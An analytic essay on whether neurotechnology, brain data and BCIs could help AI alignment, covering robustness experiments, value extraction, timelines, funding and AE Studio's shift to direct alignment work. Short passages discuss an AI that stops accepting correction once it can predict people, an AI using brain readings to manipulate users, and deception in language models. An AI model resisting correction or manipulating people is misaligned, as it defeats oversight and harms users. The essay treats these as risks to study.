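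The models also got better at tasks such as identifying phonemes and sentence types, but there they only matched a speech model that Moussa and Toneva had trained on the internal representations of Llama 2, an ordinary language model. Training on brain data did improve predictions of brain activity more than training on Llama 2 did, which matters to neuroscientists but does not by itself make a model safer.

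Researchers hope that brain data will make AI vision systems harder to fool. Adding imperceptible noise to a photograph of a chihuahua can make an image classifier label it a microwave, while people still see a dog. Mineault and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained classifiers to match both the correct labels and neural activity. In one test, data from about 8,000 mouse neurons improved accuracy on noisy images by 22.5%. Data from 188 macaque neurons improved accuracy against deliberate attacks by up to 20.9%.

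Most of these experiments compared the new classifiers with ordinary ones that had no defences. Mineault and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which a robust artificial network stood in for the brain. With the smallest dataset, ordinary training gave 45% accuracy under attack, and matching the robust network's internal activity raised this to 62%. Adversarial training, which includes attacks among the training examples, reached 68%. Combining the two methods added at most about one percentage point, and in a further simulation the benefit disappeared when the activity was too noisy. Real brain recordings are noisy, so training networks directly on brain data seems to be a limited way to make them robust.

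A model can also appear to use brain data without doing so. In *The Capacity of Thought* (2026), a small Llama model given fMRI recordings tended to ignore them and predict plausible text instead. An AI built to read people's values from their brains could likewise guess what people usually think. To detect this, researchers would need to check how well it performed without the brain signal.

Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, gives a related warning about models that predict brain activity well. A language model trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex because longer written words tend to contain more sounds. The model could no longer do this after Toneva's team removed its information about word length.

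### Theories and tools

The LessWrong commenter who used to emphasise neuroscience had a more ambitious aim than improving training data, which was to work out the human decision procedure from data on brains and behaviour and use it as a basis for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The commenter had predicted that researchers would have a tentative, neuroscience-based account of human-friendly values before anyone came close to human-level AI.

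The commenter wanted human scientists to do the work in the ordinary way, and now sees this as an approach that was not pursued. Some alignment proposals would upload wise people into computers and let them solve the problem, while others would leave it to a superintelligent AI that models the human mind.

Better instruments alone would not be enough for CEV, which also needs an account of how to get from conflicting desires to a considered view. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to quit. A perfect scanner might detect both desires, but it would not show which one the smoker would endorse after learning more and reflecting. The commenter mentions one attempt, by June Ku, to derive an idealised set of preferences from the inconsistent ones in a real brain.

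Cvitkovic puts more weight on instruments. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about the 2022 report, he wrote that computational neuroscience would eventually be useful, but that how useful depends on how well we can measure and manipulate the brain. This is compatible with the commenter's view, since nobody can test a theory of the brain without suitable data. They disagree about whether the shortage of theory or of instruments matters more.

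Mineault and colleagues call neuroscience "fundamentally data-poor", but also ask for better theories of when brain-inspired methods make AI safer. On nine visual datasets, the scores that measure how well AI models predict brain activity have barely improved in six years. Part of the problem is that the tests do not distinguish between rival theories. For example, a language model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English can predict people's brain responses equally well. More recordings of the same kind would not help much, but experiments designed to distinguish between the theories might.

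Researchers have complete access to an AI model's workings and still struggle to identify its beliefs or goals, which is a reason to doubt that better instruments for studying the brain would be enough.

### Faster AI, manipulation and mind-reading

Brain research could make AI more dangerous by making it more capable. McCay (2026) describes a hypothesis he developed with Michael Bain, called the neural democratisation of AI. Under this hypothesis, better neurotechnology would produce better models of the brain, which AI developers could use to build systems that need less data and energy. More companies and countries could then afford to build frontier AI, and governments would find it harder to regulate.

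One reply is to favour research that improves safety without greatly increasing capability, as Mineault and colleagues try to do. Byrnes's focus on innate drives may do this better than research on how the cortex learns, though better training signals could also make AI more capable. Researchers who proposed another alignment agenda that includes BCIs add that others are already advancing AI very aggressively, so any contribution from alignment research should be judged against that background. The modest results so far make rapid acceleration seem unlikely for now, but also weaken the case for large safety benefits.

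Brain data could also help an AI manipulate people. Cvitkovic suggests that devices that only read the brain would avoid much but not all of the danger. He adds that an AI able to exploit the readings might be intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe without them. This argument is less reassuring about weaker systems, because access to people's reactions might make them considerably better at manipulation. Training an AI on recordings from volunteers seems safer than giving it a live connection to its users, because the recordings would reveal less about any particular target.

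A commenter on the earlier LessWrong post warned that more brain data could make some AI systems less likely to defer to us. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical model of an AI serving a person whose goals it does not know, the AI has a reason to accept correction because it learns about those goals from being corrected. Once it can predict the person accurately, it no longer has that reason. The commenter wanted designs for which there were principled reasons to expect more data to lead to better outcomes.

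Mind-reading could also concentrate power. Cvitkovic hopes that governance, public education and differential neurotechnology development will help stop governments from using it on their citizens. But drawing human values from brain data requires the same ability to detect moral judgments that people have not chosen to express, which would be useful to both AI developers and secret police.

Developers could limit the danger by recording only a few consenting volunteers. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people at length for technical reasons, since tens or hundreds of hours from each person would help overcome noise in the data. But people willing to spend that long in a scanner would be a poor sample of humanity, and an AI trained on their brains might favor their values over everyone else's.

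## Human enhancement, timing and the comparison with direct alignment work

Neurotechnology might also help by making people better at solving the alignment problem, even if brain data never improves an AI system directly. In his 2022 report, *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic imagines devices that warn users when they are falling for a cognitive bias, show them which memories support a belief, or prevent an emotional reaction to new information. Better concentration, memory and impulse control would also help AI safety researchers. People might share memories, or the context behind an idea, more directly than speech allows. One reader of the report thought gains in wisdom and intelligence were the field's most important benefit.

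Cvitkovic also hopes for better coordination, since one developer's unsafe AI could cause a disaster even if all the others are careful. The lie detector he proposed for buyers of computing hardware could also let rival AI developers check each other's promises. But it would reveal only what a person believes at the time. A chief executive might sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model and change their mind a month later, or might not know what the engineers are doing. Developers would need to test many people repeatedly, and each side would have to trust the other's machine.

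Enhancement could be dangerous because it may change what the user values. Many of the devices people would want act on beliefs and motivation, and values depend on both. Cvitkovic gives the example of a device that raises someone's earnings and subtly reduces their empathy. People would find it hard to resist such a change because it would be a side effect of something they wanted. Afterwards they might prefer their new values, so asking whether they were happy with the device would not reveal the problem. This matters more if the users are deciding what values advanced AI should have.

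No enhancement of this kind is available yet. A reader of the 2022 report thought brain stimulation does less for healthy people than education, diet, exercise or sleep. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Shulman (2023) accepted that enhancement could help with alignment if it came at scale before artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities), but doubted that the available methods would deliver much by then.

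### The 2023 workshop and the number of connections

The January 2023 workshop on neurotechnology and alignment gathered 16 technical researchers and specialists for two hours. They sorted their ideas into six groups:

- enhancing humans
- extracting human knowledge with BCIs
- using BCIs to produce a reward signal for training AI
- studying how people form values
- emulating whole brains
- "cyborgism", which interleaves human and AI thinking

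Participants then ranked the groups by development time, feasibility and likely effect on alignment. The ideas they expected to help most were also the slowest and least feasible. Cyborgism was an exception, which they thought slow and difficult but did not expect to bring a correspondingly large benefit. These were quick judgments, and the organisers ranked cost themselves because nobody chose to join that discussion. Still, the participants had come to look for ways neurotechnology could help, so their pessimism about timing deserves some weight. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a major risk for all these approaches, which is that AGI may arrive before the hardware.

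A commenter on the write-up guessed that most of the interesting applications need "very many (>millions?)" of precise connections to the brain, which would be hard to make safely with electrodes. One of the organisers agreed. Implants that might plausibly be in people within five years had hundreds or thousands of channels, or tens of thousands at best, and each channel picks up roughly one neuron. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, getting from 10,000 neurons to a million takes about 49 years, or until around 2072. (The organiser's own date for recording every neuron in a human brain, 2104, does not follow from these figures, which give about 2195.)

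Electrodes also damage the brain. The Utah array, a standard research implant, destroys about 200 neurons for each one it records, and the newer Neuropixels probe destroys about 2.5. An opinion article in Newsday quotes Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, as saying he does not expect any electrodes to reach the brain broadly in our lifetimes.

The figure of a million connections is a guess, and some enhancements clearly need far fewer. Caffeine, for example, improves concentration without any. The objection applies mainly to ambitious ideas such as linking two people's brains, but those are also the ones that might make a researcher much better at alignment.

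### How long neurotechnologies take

Cvitkovic estimated development times from the histories of earlier devices and drugs. Adoption took 10 to 50 years from the first demonstration in humans, and Cvitkovic took 30 years as a reasonable average. Widespread adoption of a neurotechnology in under 10 years would be unprecedented.

Deep brain stimulation, which treats tremor and Parkinson's disease through implanted electrodes, took about 40 years to develop. Surgeons implanted prototypes in the late 1960s. In 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped sales until it had data from clinical trials, and no company would run trials until neurologists had agreed on clearer standards for judging improvement. The first approval came in 1997, after a pause of about 20 years.

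The Stentrode, an electrode array that doctors thread into the brain through a blood vessel, has moved faster. Its maker, Synchron, started work in 2012, published results in sheep in 2016 and, by Cvitkovic's count, reached its first human patient in 2022. The 30-year average is counted from the first human patient, so it excludes those ten years.

Cvitkovic estimates that neurotechnology could contribute to AI safety in 10 to 20 years, or between 2032 and 2042 counting from 2022. Neurotechnologies tend to take about that long to go from preclinical development to a successful demonstration in humans, and a brain-imaging method could contribute to AI safety with only a few users. A team collecting data on moral judgments, or running Emerson's fMRI experiment, needs volunteers and a working scanner but no consumer market. Widespread adoption would take longer, coming around 2052 for a technology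 first demonstrated in 2022.

The shorter estimate is reasonable for research instruments. It is less convincing for enhancement, because improving someone's reasoning takes more than recording their brain activity, and for a lie-detection agreement between AI developers, which would need many willing users. Cvitkovic also made the estimate conditional on "concerted effort". If that effort begins only in 2027, the estimate becomes 2037 to 2047, or earlier depending on how much progress medical companies have made in the meantime.

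### Which AI forecasts leave enough time

Current forecasts differ widely, partly because forecasters have different milestones in mind:

- Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, which means by 2028 or 2029, according to The Free Press Journal (October 2026) in *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.
- Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg (November 2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.
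- The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens in this century, the median expert said 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047.

If Hassabis is right, AGI will arrive three or four years before the earliest date for useful neurotechnology. Legg gives a 35% chance that Minimal AGI comes in 2028 or later, and part of that probability falls before 2032. The panel's medians are five to eight years after 2042, which leaves time for research instruments but not for a device that takes until 2052 to spread. A median also allows a substantial chance of an earlier date.

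These forecasts can all be right, since AI could match typical human thinking long before it beats strong professionals in every office job. None of them directly gives the deadline for alignment research, which is when a misaligned AI could do serious harm and people could no longer correct it. That could happen well before AI outperforms every kind of professional. If developers keep reliable control of their systems, it could instead happen some years after AGI, and neurotechnology might still be useful in those years.

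*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some people should work on things that would help if AGI is 20 or 50 years away. That is a good reason to fund some slow research, but funders should still account for the chance that it won't be ready in time. A funder who sees a 20% chance that the devices will be ready in time should value them at about a fifth of what they would be worth if that were certain.

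AI might also speed up BCI research, and one proposal is to use advanced AI for this, then use the BCIs to enhance alignment researchers. A commenter on the workshop suggested that it might be better to build good research tools now and develop the neurotechnology later, using AI models just short of the most dangerous ones, than to start laying the foundations slowly now. Shulman thinks emulating human brains is a relatively promising task for early AGI, but warns that understanding parts of the brain could let someone build AGI before anyone has emulated a particular person.

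AI could plausibly help a lot with signal decoding and device design. It would help less with the stages that held up deep brain stimulation, where companies had to agree with doctors and regulators on what counted as success and then observe patients. Non-surgical brain imaging in a few volunteers should benefit more than implants. But the same AI systems would speed up direct alignment work, probably by more, because most of it happens on computers and needs no surgery or clinical trials. Faster progress in neurotechnology would therefore not necessarily narrow the gap with direct alignment work.

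### What the devices can do in 2026

Implanted BCIs have reached the last stage before companies ask for approval. Dent (2026) reported on 26 November in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the FDA had cleared a trial for people with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has not approved the implant itself. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work so far, and the company has not said how long the new trial will last.

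In 2004 a patient controlled an artificial hand through an electrode array in the cortex, and the technology took another 22 years to reach a pivotal trial in the United States. China has moved further. Its regulator has approved one implanted BCI, made by Neuracle, according to Qian (2026) in *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车”*, an article for the business outlet Yicai. This history fits Cvitkovic's estimate of decades fairly well.

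Neuralink's implant can transform a paralysed patient's life, but it offers little to a healthy alignment researcher who can already type and talk.

Ultrasound is more relevant to Cvitkovic's argument, because in 2022 he named ultrasound imaging as a candidate for helping AI safety within 10 to 20 years. Prototypes were ten times better than fMRI in spatial resolution, temporal resolution and sensitivity. The method detects changes in blood volume, which follow the activity of neurons. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), which comes from a startup, points out that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while ultrasound could in principle record a million points across it, each less than a millimetre wide.

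In June 2026 Aleph published a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made through the intact skull using tiny bubbles. This is progress on the hardest part of the problem, which is that the skull distorts ultrasound. But the image shows where the vessels are, not what the person was thinking or doing. The best ultrasound recordings of brain activity still come from people and animals with part of the skull removed.

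These results bear on the most pessimistic comment on the 2022 report, in which the former BCI researcher who had left for investing argued that BCIs for healthy people were at a standstill. Tissue around the brain blurs signals recorded from outside, while scar tissue forms around implants and weakens the signal over time. Drugs that suppress the immune system can limit the scarring, but a healthy person is unlikely to take them just to use a BCI. The commenter added that most of the supposedly new technologies had been under discussion for about 15 years and that the field was "nowhere close to AI timelines".

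Cvitkovic replied that minimally invasive ultrasound, devices in blood vessels and light-sensitive cell therapies all get around these barriers, and that none of them existed 15 years earlier. He accepted that healthy people would adopt BCIs slowly, but repeated that AI safety does not need fast adoption. Progress in ultrasound since then supports his view that the field is not stuck, but the former researcher still seems right to doubt that it can keep pace with AI.

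### Funding and neglectedness

In 2022 Cvitkovic estimated that the world spent about $20 billion a year on neuroscience. About $4 billion a year went to developing non-drug neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, though Cvitkovic thought this figure could be off by 50% either way. Almost nobody had differential neurotechnology development as a goal. Cvitkovic found only one effort with that stated aim, Neuralink, which had raised $363 million.

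Investors have since become much more interested. Chinese BCI companies raised more than 5 billion yuan, or about $700 million, in the first half of 2026, according to Qian. At that rate, they would raise about a third of Cvitkovic's estimate for the whole world in a year. The ultrasound company Gestala raised 570 million yuan within six months of its founding. In the West, Bridge Neurotech, which also plans to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery, raised $13.5 million, according to Constantin's *'The pieces are finally in place'* (2026). Gestala's chief executive put Neuralink's spending over ten years at $1 billion and its value at $12 billion.

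Most of these investors expect to make money from medicine, at least initially. Gestala's first product is for chronic pain, with depression, addiction and stroke to follow. Neuralink remains the main company to cite AI as a motive, but its current trial is for people with ALS. A company can also want to merge people with AI without running experiments that would help alignment researchers.

The use of neurotechnology for alignment is therefore neglected, although neurotechnology as a whole is not. An alignment funder adds little by paying for hardware that medical investors already want, but might make a large difference by paying for experiments on that hardware that no medical company has a reason to run. The workshop's organisers also saw the appeal of outside money but warned that investors may ignore the questions that matter for alignment.

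Neglectedness is only a reason to look more closely at a field, since the field may be small because people tried it and concluded that something else was better.

### People, money and AE Studio's change of course

Cvitkovic's main argument for including neurotechnology in a portfolio is that it mostly does not compete with other AI safety research for talent. It needs neurobiologists, biomedical engineers and people who know how to build medical devices, few of whom would otherwise be training language models.

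This is partly right, but people do move between the fields. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We have to upgrade* left a neuroscience PhD after concluding that substantial enhancement of human intelligence was 50 to 75 years away, not 15 to 30. The commenter went into machine learning and then into full-time AI safety work, as their estimate of the time left before AGI fell from 20–30 years to 1–5. If someone like this had worked on neurotechnology instead, they would have had less time for direct alignment work.

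Money is much easier to move between fields than people are. A grant for a brain scanner could pay for research on AI models instead, even if the neuroscientist who would have used the scanner could not do that research. The workshop's organisers recognised this and wanted a closer study of the trade-offs before anyone shifted substantial resources between approaches. The talent argument shows that neurotechnology takes less from the rest of AI safety than its budget might suggest, but it is not evidence of how much neurotechnology would achieve.

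AE Studio, a software consultancy, faced this choice in deciding how to spend its own profits. In 2021 it began working on BCIs, partly because it hoped they would make people intelligent enough to help solve alignment. It built open-source tools, worked with Blackrock Neurotech and later Forest Neurotech, and beat leading neuroscience laboratories to win a competition in modelling brain recordings. As OpenAI released successive GPT models, AE Studio came to expect advanced AI sooner and judged that BCIs were unlikely to enhance people in time. From 2022 it turned to direct alignment work.

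AE Studio still draws on neuroscience. In one of its main projects, it tries to reduce deception in language models through self-other overlap, an idea from research on empathy, and it has worked with the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano on a theory of attention. Its early list of alignment ideas included training AI on neural feedback. The company still invites neurotechnologists to collaborate and offers them open-source software, though the alignment programme it now advertises is about AI systems themselves.

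AE Studio is only one company, and its decision does not prove that BCIs will be late. But it had invested in the technology, knew the engineering well and had good reason to hope the plan would work. It gave up specifically on enhancement, the slowest route, and kept borrowing ideas that needed no new device.

A neuroengineer who wants to help with alignment can reasonably stay in neurotechnology, especially if their skills would not transfer easily and their work also helps patients. They would do best to work on imaging that needs few users and to offer alignment researchers time on existing machines. Building an implant to make researchers smarter is much less likely to succeed.

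Retraining as a neurotechnologist looks like a mistake for a machine-learning researcher who can already do direct alignment work, if Hassabis's or Legg's forecast is close to right. Even if the panel's later dates are right, the researcher would give up years of useful work for benefits that start in the 2030s at the earliest. Helping a neuroscience group analyse its data would take far less time away from alignment work.

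Funders can start with small grants. Cvitkovic estimated that a workshop to plan experiments would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and near-term research and forecasting on neurotechnology under $100,000. He wanted forecasters to estimate, for example, when a scanner will predict a person's yes-or-no moral judgments with more than 90% accuracy. He also had in mind three neurotechnology organisations that needed tens of millions of dollars over about five years. Spending on that scale makes sense for a funder who puts substantial probability on AGI after 2040, or who values the medical benefits for their own sake. Other funders should probably wait until an experiment shows that brain data can help with alignment in a way that cheaper methods cannot.
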